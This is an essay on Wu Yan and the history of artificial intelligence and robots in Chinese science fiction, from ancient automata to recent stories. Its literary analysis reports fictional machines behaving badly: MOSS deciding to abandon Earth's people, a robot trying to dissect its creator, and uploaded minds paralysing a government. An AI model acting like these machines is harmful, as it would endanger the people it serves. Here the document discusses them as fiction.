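# Wu Yan on Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Chinese Science Fiction

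## Who is Wu Yan, and how does he read science fiction?

Wu Yan (吴岩, born 1962) is a Chinese science fiction writer, a professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, and one of the founders of science fiction studies in China. In a 2020 lecture and a 2023 book chapter, he traced how Chinese authors imagined thinking machines, from an artificial performer in an ancient tale to the robots of the early 1980s, where his detailed account ends. Other critics and the novelists themselves are the main guides to the large body of Chinese fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) written since then.

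### A short timeline of Chinese science fiction

Chinese science fiction has stopped and restarted several times. The dates below come mostly from the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *China* and from Wu's survey for English readers, *Great Wall Planet* (2013).

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1902–1911 | In the last years of the Qing dynasty the genre arrives from Europe by way of Japan. Lu Xun, later a famous novelist, translates Jules Verne from a Japanese edition. *Tales of the Moon Colony* (1904–05) is among the first Chinese works. |
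| 1912–1949 | Under the Republic, Lao She publishes *Cat Country*, a satire about cat people on Mars, and Gu Junzheng writes stories under the influence of Verne and H. G. Wells. |
| 1949–1966 | The People's Republic takes over the Soviet view that science fiction should popularise science. Most stories are short and for children. |
| 1966–1976 | Science fiction vanishes during the Cultural Revolution. |
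| 1978–1983 | The genre revives with Reform and Opening Up, the economic and social reforms that began in 1978 under Deng Xiaoping. Nearly a thousand titles appear. |
| From 1983 | A political campaign against "spiritual pollution" ends the boom. |
| 1990s to now | Growth resumes around the magazine *Science Fiction World*. Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels later win a general readership at home and abroad. |

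The entry for 1949 is the most relevant to the robots. For decades, the official form of Chinese science fiction was popular-science fiction, stories written mainly to teach science. Wu thinks this gave writers a nearly impossible task. Under Soviet theory, authors were supposed to show how a scientist's imagination works and to portray a communist future free of class struggle. But Wu observes that Chinese writers had no idea what real scientists were thinking and did not know how to build a drama without complicated relations between people.

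Kunze, in *Displaced Fantasy*, ties the revival's official purpose to the Four Modernisations, the government's 1978 programme for agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. The revival also started a quarrel about whether science fiction belonged to science or to literature. Zhan (詹, 2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型*, treats this quarrel as the turning point of the period. The quarrel was dangerous for authors because Marxism counted as the one correct science, so a charge of pseudoscience implied that a work was anti-Marxist. A palaeontologist made that charge against Ye Yonglie, the star author of the day, over a story in which dinosaurs come back to life.

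Wu told the Chinese news site Huanqiu in 2019 that every great advance of the genre came during an important transition in the state and society. The dates fit, but the rule is loose, because almost any decade of the Chinese twentieth century could be called a transition of some sort.

### From teenage author to professor

Wu lived through the collapse of the 1980s as one of its smaller targets. He told his story to the journalist Yang Xujie in an interview from 2009, which appeared as *亲历中国科幻 30 年* ("Living through thirty years of Chinese science fiction"). He grew up in Beijing, in the compound of an air force performing troupe. During the Cultural Revolution he and other children climbed through a window into its reading room, where the forbidden books lay under dust, Verne among them. He was publishing stories while still at school. Ye Yonglie described him to foreign readers as the youngest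 science fiction writer in China, and Wu thinks this is how he got drawn into the trouble. *China Youth Daily* attacked his story "The Abyss of Gravitational Waves" because it turned a scientist into a madman. After 1984, he says, no publisher in the country would bring out science fiction books. (Magazines did go on printing stories: Wei (尉) has studied those of 1984 to 1990 and finds more range in them than the period's reputation suggests.)

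Older writers had advised Wu Yan that a science fiction author must study science. He applied to study physics, failed chemistry and the foreign language, and a year later entered Beijing Normal University, where he studied psychology. He joined the staff in 1986 and taught organisational psychology. In 1991 the university encouraged its teachers to offer electives, and Wu proposed one on science fiction. He needed a senior scholar to front it and found Wang Furen, a Lu Xun specialist, whose opening lecture argued that Chinese history had not provided the literary conditions for the genre. More than 130 students enrolled the first time and over 600 at the peak. The course ran until 2001, and two well-known authors, Yang Peng and Xing He, were students in the same class.

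SUSTech's profile *WU Yan* credits him with the first science fiction curriculum in China, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Wu Dingbo and Philip Smith with the first academic course. Wu Yan's more distinctive achievement is probably the master's programme. In 2003 a professor of children's literature invited him to make science fiction a research field within Chinese literature, and he took three students that year and about two a year afterwards.

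He moved to Shenzhen in 2017 and set up the Research Center for Science and Human Imagination, which combines psychology, the study of the future and science fiction. An interview by the philosopher Nicola Liberati, *Science Fiction Literature and Its Role in Society, Research, and Academia* (2022), gives the year of the move as 2007, but its biographical note gives 2017, and in 2009 Wu was still describing his duties in Beijing to Yang. In June 2020 he became the first Chinese scholar to receive the Science Fiction Research Association's Thomas D. Clareson Award, as Edwards (2020) reported in *Humanities Professor wins Thomas D. Clareson Award*.

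His fiction includes *Spiritual Quest*, *Life and Death of the Sixth Day* and *China Orbit* (2020). His scholarly books include *Outline of Science Fiction Literature* (2011), which sets out his main theory, and *History of Chinese Science Fiction in the 20th Century* (2022), which covers the material that his account of AI in Chinese science fiction draws on.

### A literature from the margins

That past helps explain why Wu defines science fiction against popular science. He told Yang that in popular-science writing, science prevails in any conflict and both author and work serve it, whereas science fiction follows the laws of literature. He described the quarrel of the 1980s as a breakout from popular science, but added that the writers who led it overstated their case, because fiction close to science is also legitimate. He sees two lines of descent in the genre. One runs from Lu Xun,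 who wanted fiction to spread science, through Gu Junzheng to Liu Cixin. The other runs from the reformer Liang Qichao, who wanted fiction to renew the culture, through Lao She to Han Song, a contemporary author of dark satires.

*Outline of Science Fiction Literature* turns this into a theory centred on marginality, in which modernisation pushes certain groups to the edge of society and they write science fiction in response. Wu sorts the writers into four "author clusters" by how they react. The critic Li Zhaoxin reviewed the book warmly in *为了前进而放置的里程碑* (2012) ("A milestone set down in order to move forward") but objected that Wu never explains how he picked the groups. Li thought three groups would work just as well (bystanders, advocates and critics of modernisation). Li also thought that the genre's experimental character, which Wu mentions too, describes it better than its marginal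 position.

### Three modes of imagination and five techniques

Wu's later article, *Imagination in Chinese Science Fiction* (2020), moves from the writers to what they do. Wu calls imagination the lifeline of the genre and finds three modes of it in twentieth-century Chinese work: desire, possibility and principles. Authors convey these through at least five techniques: neologisms, verisimilitude, temporal disjunction, situational extremes and metaphorization. The article's abstract lists the terms without defining them. The definitions that follow use the words' ordinary meanings, and neither they nor the machine examples are Wu's.

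One machine can illustrate all three modes. In the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), from a story by Liu Cixin, people try to move the Earth away from a dying sun, and an AI system, MOSS, commands a space station. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises a 2020 seminar at which the novelist Fei Dao discussed it. Imagination in the mode of desire starts from a wish, here to keep the Earth and to have a guardian that never tires. Possibility starts from a "what if": if a machine could run such a station, what would it do when the plan began to fail? "Principles" is the least clear of the three. It could mean laws of nature, from which an author works out the consequences, or it could mean rules of conduct. MOSS suits the second sense, because it calculates that the rational course is to abandon the people on Earth, and the heroes reject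 the rule behind that calculation.

The techniques are easier to recognise:

- A neologism is a coined term. Zhang (2024), in *Integrating Humans with Machines*, retells a scene from February 1963 in which a boy puts on a steel helmet, the "BBC", to broadcast a message. It has nothing to do with the British broadcaster.
- Verisimilitude is the detail that makes an invention believable. The same boy is out collecting ore, has taken shelter from the rain, and must calm himself against the noise before he can tune in.
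- Temporal disjunction is a break between the time of the story and the time of its audience. MOSS belongs to a future in which the sun is about to explode.
- A situational extreme is a crisis that forces a choice which ordinary life would let everyone avoid, such as whether to give up the Earth.
- Metaphorization makes the machine stand for something else. The novelist Xia Jia reads the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", as the labour force of capitalism, intelligent but without souls.

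This classification is fairly loose, and a single film can fall under most of the headings. Wu seems to intend it partly as a programme, since he ends the article by calling on Chinese authors to drop false ideas about imagination and establish more modes. None of the categories depends on whether a story gets anything right about machines.

### Reasoning and narrative as two routes to the future

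Wu comes closest to that question in the 2022 interview. He told Liberati that scientists work by abstraction. They idealise an object, isolate it, give it a clear structure and then reason to a conclusion. Outside the laboratory, everything is entangled, happens in time and depends on the character of the people involved. A narrative follows those people through events and choices. "While sciences are about knowledge, narratives are about time," he says. The same starting point can therefore lead to millions of stories, each a possible arrangement of events. A scientist will find a narrative full of gaps, but Wu replies that what looks inappropriate to the scientist is exactly what human behaviour produces. Science and narrative therefore lead to different futures, and he thinks anyone who wants to deal with the future needs both.

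MOSS is a good test case, though Wu does not use it. It reasons as his scientists do, reducing the situation to a few quantities and drawing a conclusion from them. It does not account for the fact that people may refuse to be written off, and that their refusal changes the situation it was calculating.

But an audience can't learn from such a story how likely a machine is to abandon its crew, because the screenwriters made up the machine, the people and the people's choices. Wu's millions of stories make this problem worse, because if every one of them is valuable then none counts against any other, whereas a scientific forecast can turn out wrong. Wu is aware that fiction makes a poor science. In the same interview, he says that the American writers around John W. Campbell and Isaac Asimov tried to ground the genre as a "real science" and to some degree failed.

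A story can at least show that a course of events is coherent, given a particular machine and particular people, and it can raise a question that an abstract version left out. Thought experiments do roughly the same, and Wu had already told Yang that science fiction is a great place for them. Feng (2026), in *Beyond poetic nostalgia*, makes a similar case to specialists in technology assessment, the field that tries to judge technologies before their effects are fully known. Feng argues that fiction helps form the frameworks through which a society interprets a technology. For example, stories about robots can help people see robotic companions as normal. However, stories that were wrong about robots could influence readers just as well.

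Wu's own evidence is of the same kind. He likes to cite the astronomer Carl Sagan, who became fascinated by Mars through science fiction, later learned from factual books how much the novels had got wrong, and was still grateful for the novels. He also told Yang about a foreign experiment in which children read a piece of science fiction and one of popular science, then took a test immediately and another two months later. Popular science did better at first, but the fiction did more for lasting interest. Wu gave neither the researchers' names nor any figures, so the experiment is weak evidence, and it measures motivation more than insight.

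Li is blunter. Wu's *Outline* credits the genre with knowledge from beyond the present boundary of science, but Li would call most of it pseudo-knowledge, because either science has already refuted it or nothing ever could. On that view a robot story teaches its readers very little about robots, though it may still be good evidence about the people who wrote and read it, and about what they thought a machine was for. Wu's history of AI stories needs only that kind of evidence, so it can do without the grander claim about routes to the future.

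### Where Wu writes about AI

That history is recorded in two main places. The first is a keynote that Wu gave on 17 November 2020 at an online seminar held by the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The critic Sanfeng gave the other keynote, on recent fiction, and four novelists followed in a round table. The Berggruen Institute published a summary by two undergraduates, Xu Caidan and Lan Tianmeng, rather than a transcript. This matters for anyone quoting it, because only some sentences include the words "according to Wu". Others, including the broadest statements about how robot stories developed, aren't attributed to any speaker, and may be Wu's conclusions or the students' condensation of them.

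The second is chapter 23 of *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection about how different cultures picture intelligent machines, edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal and published by Oxford University Press. According to its subtitle, Wu's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence in Chinese Science Fiction", runs from the Spring and Autumn period, which began in the eighth century BC, to Deng Xiaoping's time. The chapter starts on page 361 and the next one on page 373, so it covers more than 2,500 years in about twelve pages.

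## How did the robot change from servant to moral problem?

Wu's history of thinking machines covers antiquity, modern stories from before the reforms, and the burst of writing between 1978 and 1983. The Berggruen Institute's seminar summary gives his conclusions about the pre-reform stories but hardly any titles, so testing those conclusions requires consulting the stories, mostly through critics' retellings.

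### The performer that winked

The oldest machine in the account is an entertainer. *Peculiar Devices* (Sun, 2025) retells the tale of Yan Shi, a craftsman who presents King Mu of Zhou with a lifelike figure. It sings when someone presses its cheeks and dances when someone holds its hand. At the end of the show it winks at the king's concubines, and the furious king orders Yan Shi's execution. To save himself, Yan Shi takes the figure apart and shows that it is only wood and leather, joined with resin and coloured with pigments. It has a full set of artificial organs, and it cannot talk without its heart or walk without its kidneys. The king calms down and wonders aloud whether human skill can match the work of nature.

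The machine sings and dances when touched, but it winks without being prompted. So the earliest story in Wu's history already has a machine that seems to want something, and a ruler who holds its maker responsible. The death sentence also had some basis outside the story. Sun cites the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, which prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with "peculiar devices".

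The tale's date is uncertain because scholars dispute the date of the *Liezi*, the Daoist classic that contains it. Tradition credits the book to Lie Yukou, a thinker of the Warring States period (fifth to third century BC), and the title of Wu's chapter in *Imagining AI* names that period, which fits the traditional dating. Many modern scholars think the surviving text took shape in the third or fourth century AD, perhaps with older material in it, and Sun calls it a third-century work. (King Mu reigned in the tenth century BC, but that dates only the setting.) If the later date is right, the tale could be some seven hundred years younger than tradition holds, and it would come from an age with real automata at court. Sun mentions a third-century emperor who enjoyed water-powered acrobats that tossed balls and climbed ropes, so the author may have been exaggerating a machine that people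 had seen.

Other old anecdotes describe machines that are more like servants. In a Tang dynasty collection, a county magistrate builds wooden figures that pour wine for his guests, and sing and play music at anyone who doesn't finish a cup. An engineer in the same book makes a wooden monk that holds out a bowl and says "Alms!" when the bowl is full, and people give money just to hear it speak.

### Tea, machine teachers and a decoy

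According to Wu, the stories written before the reforms make little distinction between computers, robots and artificial intelligence, and tend to show all of them as educational and obedient servants of humankind. The everyday Chinese word for a computer, *diannao*, means "electronic brain", which makes it easy to imagine a calculating machine as a mind. Some of these stories already use the term "artificial intelligence", according to the seminar summary.

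The claim that robots were first portrayed as servants holds up well for the last years of the Qing dynasty. Batson, in *Robots in Chinese literature circa 1902*, quotes the historian Craig A. Smith on Wu Jianren's novel *The New Story of the Stone*, a newspaper serial of 1905 and 1906. Its hero, Jia Baoyu, borrowed from the eighteenth-century classic *Dream of the Red Chamber*, enters a technological utopia through a "civilisation mirror" and is immediately served tea by a talking mechanical boy. The philosopher Kang Youwei gave mechanical servants a political purpose in his *Book of Great Unity*, a utopian treatise that he probably finished in 1902. He wanted to abolish the servant class, and machines would let people still be served. In his future, machines shaped like birds and beasts do the work of slaves and servants, and dinner may rise through the floor on a table from the kitchen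 below.

*The Machine Wife*, a novel of 1907, fits much less well. In the plot as Zhu Qinxue (2024) describes it in *幻想恋人与情感转移* ("Imaginary lovers and emotional transference"), a Frenchman in Italy falls hopelessly in love with a beautiful woman who smiles and throws him a flower. She is an inflatable figure that can move and smile but not speak. Specialists in Paris built her to look like a local courtesan, whose ally uses the figure as bait in a plan to avenge the courtesan's family. When the Frenchman learns the truth, he shows no grief and marries the real woman. Zhu explains that the machine works like a mirror, because the Frenchman puts his feelings into it and then reads its mechanical smile as an answer.

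This machine teaches nobody anything, and it obeys its owner by deceiving someone else. The novel is imperfect evidence about Chinese imagination because the back cover credits a Japanese author and it is probably a translation, though no one has found the original. Chinese readers certainly knew it, since a second publisher reissued it in 1909 and a newspaper ran the whole text again in 1912. However, publishers sold it as romance or detective fiction, so a historian who looks only at science fiction could easily miss it.

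Zhu also found an article from the same year, 1907, proposing that "machine teachers" using phonographs replace human ones. These machines are a literal version of Wu's educational servant. But the blurring of robot and computer cannot apply to a period without computers, so examples of it must come from stories written in the 1950s or later.

### Learning machines in the 1960s

The best test from that time is "A Strange Robot Dog" by Xiao Jianheng, who reappears in Wu's account of the reform years. Zhang discusses the story as part of a 1963 collection. A boy, Xiao Fan, gets a toy dog named Kaman for his birthday from his uncle, a biophysicist. Kaman grows attached to its owners and leads some lost children home. When told to fetch a hat, it finds a shortcut after a single try. Xiao Fan begins to doubt that Kaman is a toy, so his uncle takes him to an "Animal Simulation Laboratory" full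 of iron-skinned animals, where scientists explain that Kaman is a "logic machine". A computer in its head takes in information from electronic eyes and microphones. Kaman follows a preset program, but it can also adjust and improve its actions in new surroundings.

Wu's description fits this story in nearly every respect. The dog is a robot with a computer for a brain, it behaves intelligently, it helps children, and the laboratory visit is a science lesson. The uncle credits the dog to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He then tells the boy that no matter how ingenious machines become, they will never keep up with the bodies of people and animals.

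Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor", also from 1963, has a less capable servant. A commune's only doctor is a square machine with stethoscopes and other instruments, which examines patients and prescribes medicine by itself. It gets complicated cases wrong, and the villagers complain. The protagonists attach a television so that human doctors can diagnose from a distance, using the machine's test results. The villagers then call it "our doctor" instead of "that machine", and the narrator suspects they would refuse to exchange it for a living doctor. The machine obeys throughout, but Zhang points out that the humans now follow its procedures and serve as its technical support, while it gets the villagers' affection.

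Politics helped keep the robot a servant in Chinese fiction. In the mid-1950s, Chinese editors translated "cybernetics" as *kongzhi lun*, "theory of control", rejecting a term that meant "brain mechanism theory". Their choice drew attention to factories and away from minds. In December 1963, Mao Zedong annotated a report on Soviet debates about thinking machines. He derided those who wanted more research on human–machine symbiosis as "reconciliationists", and described as "prudent" those who held that only humans can create. Zhang argues that people in these debates had little fear that machines would harm or replace anyone, but worried that a thinking machine would undermine the Marxist view of thought as a product of labour and social relations.

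The robots in Chinese stories of the early 1960s were obedient, but Chinese readers had also met a rebellious one. In 1963 the magazine *Science Pictorial* serialised "Siema", a Soviet story by Anatoly Dneprov in which a robot becomes conscious and tries to dissect its living creator to study his nervous system. Three years later, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, the magazine denounced its decision to print the story and called the idea of machines dominating humans reactionary and anti-scientific.

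### Xiao Jianheng and the limits of the machine

In the seminar summary, Xiao Jianheng and Wei Yahua represent the deeper stories of 1978 to 1983. A garbled sentence connects Xiao with algorithms, machine learning and situational awareness (a machine's understanding of its surroundings), but reads as though he were a historian calling the period a "moment of enlightenment". He was one of the period's leading authors, and two of his stories are the most likely candidates for what Wu had in mind.

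"Professor Shalom's Error" appeared in December 1980 in *People's Literature*, the country's most authoritative literary magazine. In Zhan's summary, the professor tries to reform street children with robots and fails because a machine can never simulate a person's particular temperament and complicated psychology. Educational robots were stock figures in the older stories, but here they cannot do the job. Wu's phrase "situational awareness" could describe what they lack, though that is a guess about Wu's meaning.

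The other candidate is "Qiao Er Falls Ill". Zhan dates it to 1981, while *Chinese Science Fiction* (Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024) dates it to 1982. Wei Longfei, who studied the stories of the later 1980s, calls it "The Robot Qiao Er Falls Ill" and counts it among the period's sharp criticisms of social reality. None of these critics mentions algorithms or machine learning in connection with either story. Of Xiao's works, the 1963 robot dog story best fits "machine learning".

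### Lili, the wife who did as she was told

Wei Yahua, born in Xi'an in 1949, wrote the story that shows the change most clearly. Critics disagree about its title. Zhan cites it as "Dream of the Land of Tenderness" (*Wenrou zhi xiang de meng*), in *Beijing Literature*, January 1981, pages 14 to 24. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wei Yahua* gives the same magazine and month but the title "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife", and uses the "Dream" title for a sequel that ran in *Yanhe* from May to July 1982. Song and colleagues treat both as titles of the same 1981 story.

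The date of the first story is well established, and Zhan's page reference supports "Dream of the Land of Tenderness" over the divorce title. The Encyclopedia has probably swapped the two titles. It also lists a 1981 book under the divorce title, a year before the sequel, which remains unexplained.

The story takes place in an overpopulated future where most men must accept an android instead of a human wife. The narrator, an unnamed scientist, chooses the submissive Lili, a "traditional Chinese model". She follows his orders so exactly that she destroys his priceless research papers. Wei presented this as a science lesson, as the rules of the genre required. He pretended to be exposing flaws in Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which he jokingly passed off as an established doctrine of cybernetics in the bourgeois West.

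Under the three laws Asimov made up for his fictional robots, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. Lili can destroy the papers without breaking any of these laws, at least if "harm" means bodily harm. Nobody gets hurt, so she is required to obey the order under the second law. To save the papers, she would have needed to understand what her husband wanted as well as what he said, and to have permission to question him, but he had picked a model without that permission.

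In the sequel, the husband orders Lili to educate herself. She obeys by reading the history of feminism, then calls him a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce. Most of the story is a courtroom drama about her "programming", and according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the arguments draw more on China's newly revised Marriage Law than on science fiction.

Zhan, who discusses only the first part of the story, takes it to show that a soulless robot capable only of absolute obedience cannot be a human being's companion. On this reading, the machine is the problem in the marriage. The Encyclopedia instead treats Lili as an allegory of women's position, which puts the fault in the man for wanting such a wife. The sequel supports the Encyclopedia's reading, because Lili acquires a mind of her own and the marriage gets worse. This also means that the "moral codes" in Wei's fiction are largely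 codes for husbands and wives. His readers could learn something about commands and intentions from Lili, but the story was not mainly a proposal for governing robots.

Wei's other machine of 1981 is Fang Fang, the robot doctor in "A Curious Case". Unlike the commune's doctor of 1963, Fang Fang treats leukaemia and advanced liver cancer without human help. Zhang reports an objection from the scholar Xiao Liu, who compares Fang Fang with the expert systems of the time, a form of symbolic AI that used logic to apply explicit rules taken from specialists. These systems only looked independent, since they relied on physicians, programmers and the "knowledge engineers" who turned expertise into rules. The fictional robot had become more autonomous partly because the story left these people out.

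### Does the sequence hold?

One of the unattributed passages in the seminar summary describes the period as a development from robots to algorithms, then to autonomous learning, and finally to moral rules. The dates fit this sequence poorly. Xiao's dog was already learning from experience in 1963. His story about Professor Shalom and Wei's first story about Lili came out one month apart, too close together for one to represent a later stage. Wei's two stories even reverse the order, since Lili's obedience causes the moral trouble and she learns afterwards.

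However, the kind of failure did change between the robots of 1963 and those of 1981. In "The Rural Doctor" the machine falls short and better equipment solves the problem, whereas Lili works as designed and the problem is the design itself. This change supports the broad outline of Wu's history, even if it doesn't support the four steps.

A change of readership probably explains much of it. Most science fiction of the early 1960s was for children, and a children's publisher was unlikely to want a story about a bad marriage. By 1981 the main literary magazines were printing science fiction for adults, and "Dream of the Land of Tenderness" won a *Beijing Literature* prize. Zhan also connects the stories with a wider revival of humanism after the Cultural Revolution, when writers of every kind were turning to human nature as a subject. Writers also had more foreign models, because China translated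 more science fiction, including Asimov's, between 1979 and 1984 than in the previous seven decades of the century. The older kind of story continued too, and popular science for children remained one of the main types.

The summary also describes a public that first saw robots as servants and later worried about the moral codes governing AI. The response to Wei offers little evidence for this. His stories won a prize, and the critics who attacked them in 1982 called them subversive of Chinese society, which is a complaint about people rather than robots. AI researchers had a different concern. They founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981 partly to separate their field from pseudoscience and science fiction, according to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*. The blurring that Wu found in the stories evidently bothered these researchers.

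### The campaign of 1983

Until 1983 the defenders of science fiction could answer their critics. When a critic attacked a story by Ye Yonglie in 1982, twelve writers published a joint letter supporting Ye. The campaign against "spiritual pollution" made the argument one-sided. Zhan traces the campaign to a dispute inside the Party in March 1983, after the cultural official Zhou Yang gave a speech on Marxism, humanism and alienation. Deng Xiaoping spoke about "spiritual pollution" at a Party plenum on 11 and 12 October. That autumn the national association of popular-science writers held two meetings on pollution in its field, and science fiction was the main target. On 5 November *People's Daily* warned that a very small number of science fiction works showed bad political tendencies.

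One speaker at these meetings, the engineer Mao Yisheng, accused writers of spreading "so-called humanism" and the idea that socialism could alienate people. That charge nearly fit the robot stories, whose point, as Zhan reads them, was that human beings are more than obedient mechanisms. But Zhan thinks the popular thrillers suffered most.

Song and colleagues note that the campaign peaked in mid-November and had faded by the spring of 1984, so it cannot explain the long slump by itself. Zheng Wenguang, one of the leading authors, had stopped writing in April 1983 after a stroke. Wei moved to realist fiction, though he was writing about robot stand-ins again by 1989. In December 1984, the government told most literary magazines to cover their own costs. Two magazines were still publishing science fiction in 1985, and one in 1986.

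Tong Enzheng, another veteran of the 1960s, retold the Yan Shi tale in 1983 as "The Death of the World's First Robot". Zhan connects the story with an official call for literature in a national style, which led science fiction writers to look for Chinese material.

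## What do later writers do with AI?

Wu says very little about AI stories after 1983. The Berggruen Institute's seminar summary attributes one sentence on the subject to him. He believes that recent fiction owes much to the early reform years, and that those stories deserve closer study, together with the ones from a "transitional period" between 1984 and 2000. The sentences around it, which may be his or the students', add that AI storytelling has taken off since 1984 and become more varied. They also describe today's plots as often pitting humans against post-human species, meaning beings that grow out of humanity or replace it. Detailed readings of the stories come from other critics and from the novelists. (Wu and Fang Xiaoqing did write an essay on Liu Cixin as a "new classicist", a label that Song (2015), in *After 1989*, rejects, partly because Liu's work is so rich in cybernetic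 and post-human images.)

The growth is real, but it can hardly have begun in 1984, when by Wu's own account publishers stopped bringing out science fiction books. It is easier to see much later, in Peng's (彭, 2024) survey of the Chinese science fiction novels of 2023, *2023年度中文长篇科幻小说创作综述*, which names AI as a new area of growth. The point about competition is more doubtful, because Zhan (2026), in *当代中国科幻小说的青春叙事及其诗学精神流变*, finds that writers have moved from conflict between people and technology towards coexistence since the early 2000s. But Zhan studies coming-of-age plots, so the two descriptions may fit different books.

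Zhan had earlier argued that in the transitional period after the 1983 campaign, the genre gained in artistry and humanist feeling while its imagination narrowed. However, the best-known AI novel of those years is broad in its imagination. No publisher has ever issued it as a book.

### An uprising of uploaded minds

Liu Cixin was a computer engineer in his twenties when he began *China 2185* in February 1989. In Song's retelling, a young engineer crosses Tiananmen Square at night, enters Mao's mausoleum and scans the dead brain cells, which gives Mao a simulated consciousness in cyberspace. Five other dead old men also gain simulated consciousnesses. An uprising then paralyses the government, but Mao did not start it. One of the others, an ordinary old man, has copied himself millions of times and founded a virtual nation called the Huaxia Republic. It lasts two hours in the outside world,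 which is 850 years for its citizens. The government shuts down the whole internet and the republic disappears. Afterwards Mao's ghost tells China's young female leader that any attempt at immortality is futile.

These minds are copied from people rather than programmed. They compete with the living and lose, because the living control the network they run on. They could also have been their heirs, but the most famous of them refuses that role.

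The novel fits the description of competition with post-humans very well but gives much less support to Wu's claim of a debt. Xiao Jianheng and Wei Yahua wrote about machines whose service fails, whereas nobody created the old man to serve anyone. Song treats 1989 as the start of a new kind of Chinese science fiction that complicates the utopian thinking of the previous hundred years. He credits Zheng Wenguang's generation with some dystopian reflections on politics, but adds that the campaign soon silenced them.

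### From rules to learning

The seminar's other keynote speaker, Zhang Feng, is a visiting researcher at Wu's centre in Shenzhen and writes under the name Sanfeng. He explains recent fiction by the shift from symbolic AI, the rule-based approach of the old expert systems, to connectionism. In a connectionist system, programmers build a network of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the strengths of the connections change as the network processes examples. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, and it can be very hard to explain.

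This affects plots. Wei could build a marriage story on three laws and an order they did not cover. A machine that learns has something more like an upbringing, so the author has to decide who raised it and what it learned from. Sanfeng's pioneering example is *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, by the American writer Ted Chiang, in which people bring up digital creatures over many years. His Chinese examples are Xia Jia's "Let's Have a Talk", Hao Jingfang's "Where Are You", Chen Qiufan's "Image Builder" and Mu Ming's "Forging Dreams", which are all about where a machine's soul or consciousness comes from.

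Sanfeng also thinks an AI character is more credible when theories about algorithms support it. This scientific standard is surprising from a colleague of Wu's, because Wu's generation fought hard to have science fiction judged as literature.

He also sorts stories into near, middle and far future, and wants authors to concentrate on the near future, where AI is already causing emotional and ethical conflicts for ordinary people. He sees the influence of the British television series *Black Mirror* in many near-future stories, including Xia's "Into the River", Baoshu's "My Girl", Chen's "The Algorithms for Life" and Hao's "The Question of Love". Sanfeng hopes that such fiction can stay ahead of science and also calm a fearful public. It isn't obvious that one story can do both, and *Black Mirror* is an odd model for fiction meant to calm people.

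### A double and a butler

Hao's AI stories appeared in her 2017 collection *Humanity's Other Shore*. Huang (2024) gives the closest reading of them in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, a doctoral thesis that compares them with Asimov's.

In "Where Are You", Ren Yi's company sells a service called Doppelganger, which learns its owner's personality along forty dimensions and stands in when the owner is busy. While Ren Yi is quarrelling with his girlfriend Susu, his double speaks first, in his voice, to comfort her. He feels as if his soul had left his body and were looking back at him, but Susu just finds him insincere. The service fails to attract customers. Huang points out that once the double has spoken, Ren Yi's own reply becomes the copy. The machine thus becomes a rival by working as designed, which is also how Wei's Lili did her damage.

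"The Question of Love" is about the unhappy Lin family and their humanoid butler, Chen Da. The son, Shanshui, resents Chen Da for having the closeness with their father that he lacks. The daughter, Caomu, considers Chen Da her most reliable companion until one night she sees him open his chest and take out the batteries. When she asks whether he has emotions, he replies that he has many embedded modules but nothing produced by glands, and he regards human feeling as a primitive disturbance of reason. He also spends time in Pantheon, an online community of superintelligent "gods" who think of people as statistics.

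Hao defends the missing emotions in an essay in the same book. She argues that human emotions are biochemical and depend on hormones, so a purely electronic system may have difficulty producing anything similar. She is right almost by definition if an emotion is the chemistry itself. But if an emotion is what the chemistry does, such as directing attention or attaching one creature to another, other materials might do it too. Asimov's robot Andrew takes the second view when he asks for a "functional definition" of the brain.

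Another of Hao's stories, "Immortality Hospital," complicates her position. The hospital secretly replaces dying patients with clones whose minds develop under the guidance of a computer chip. Qian Rui finds the copy of his mother gentle, distant and hard to move. But he turns out to be a clone too, and he has plenty of feelings. Huang says the story never explains this difference. Qian Rui's case shows that a chip-guided mind need not be cold, though it doesn't refute the biochemical argument, because clones have hormones.

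Hao's butler has much the same limit as the robots of Xiao Jianheng's Professor Shalom. This resemblance is consistent with Wu's claim of a debt, but it is the only evidence for it. Hao had a more immediate reason to think about AI, since her work at the China Development Research Foundation included a project on AI and employment that began in 2017. Her greatest fear is that people will come to resemble AI by believing that their data represent everything about them, and her machines serve as a warning against this.

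### Toys with a language of their own

Xia Jia's "Let's Have a Talk" (2015) best fits Sanfeng's account. According to Writing Atlas's synopsis, someone calls a linguist to a dark room in the middle of the night, where she learns that intelligent toys have invented a language. The toys look like baby seals, and their makers designed them to learn human speech, but no human can understand what they now say to one another. The linguist proposes to go and talk to them.

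Xia discussed the story in a May 2026 lecture, reported in Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *Understanding Others, Embracing Difference* (2026). Her linguist is a young Chinese woman who greets the unknown in her mother tongue, and Xia sees language in the story as a bridge between forms of life. The story never states the narrator's gender, so the illustrator first drew a man, and Xia wrote to the editor to have the picture changed.

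The seals are like children who have become strangers to the people who made them. The most similar character in earlier Chinese fiction is probably Kaman, a toy dog from 1963 that can learn. Scientists could explain Kaman to his owner, but nobody can explain the seals to Xia's linguist. If Kaman did influence Xia, the influence comes from before the period Wu names.

Machines appear as companions again in *Goodnight, Melancholy* (Xia, 2017), first published in Chinese in 2015. Its narrator sews the cotton body of a robot called Lindy. The story also imagines Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, in the last years of his life. He types his troubles to a conversation program named Christopher, tells it "I love you" and teaches it to say the same. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, Nummi (2022) reads the story as a vision of emotionally intelligent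 AI. But because Turing taught Christopher that reply, it shows much more about his loneliness than about any feelings the program might have.

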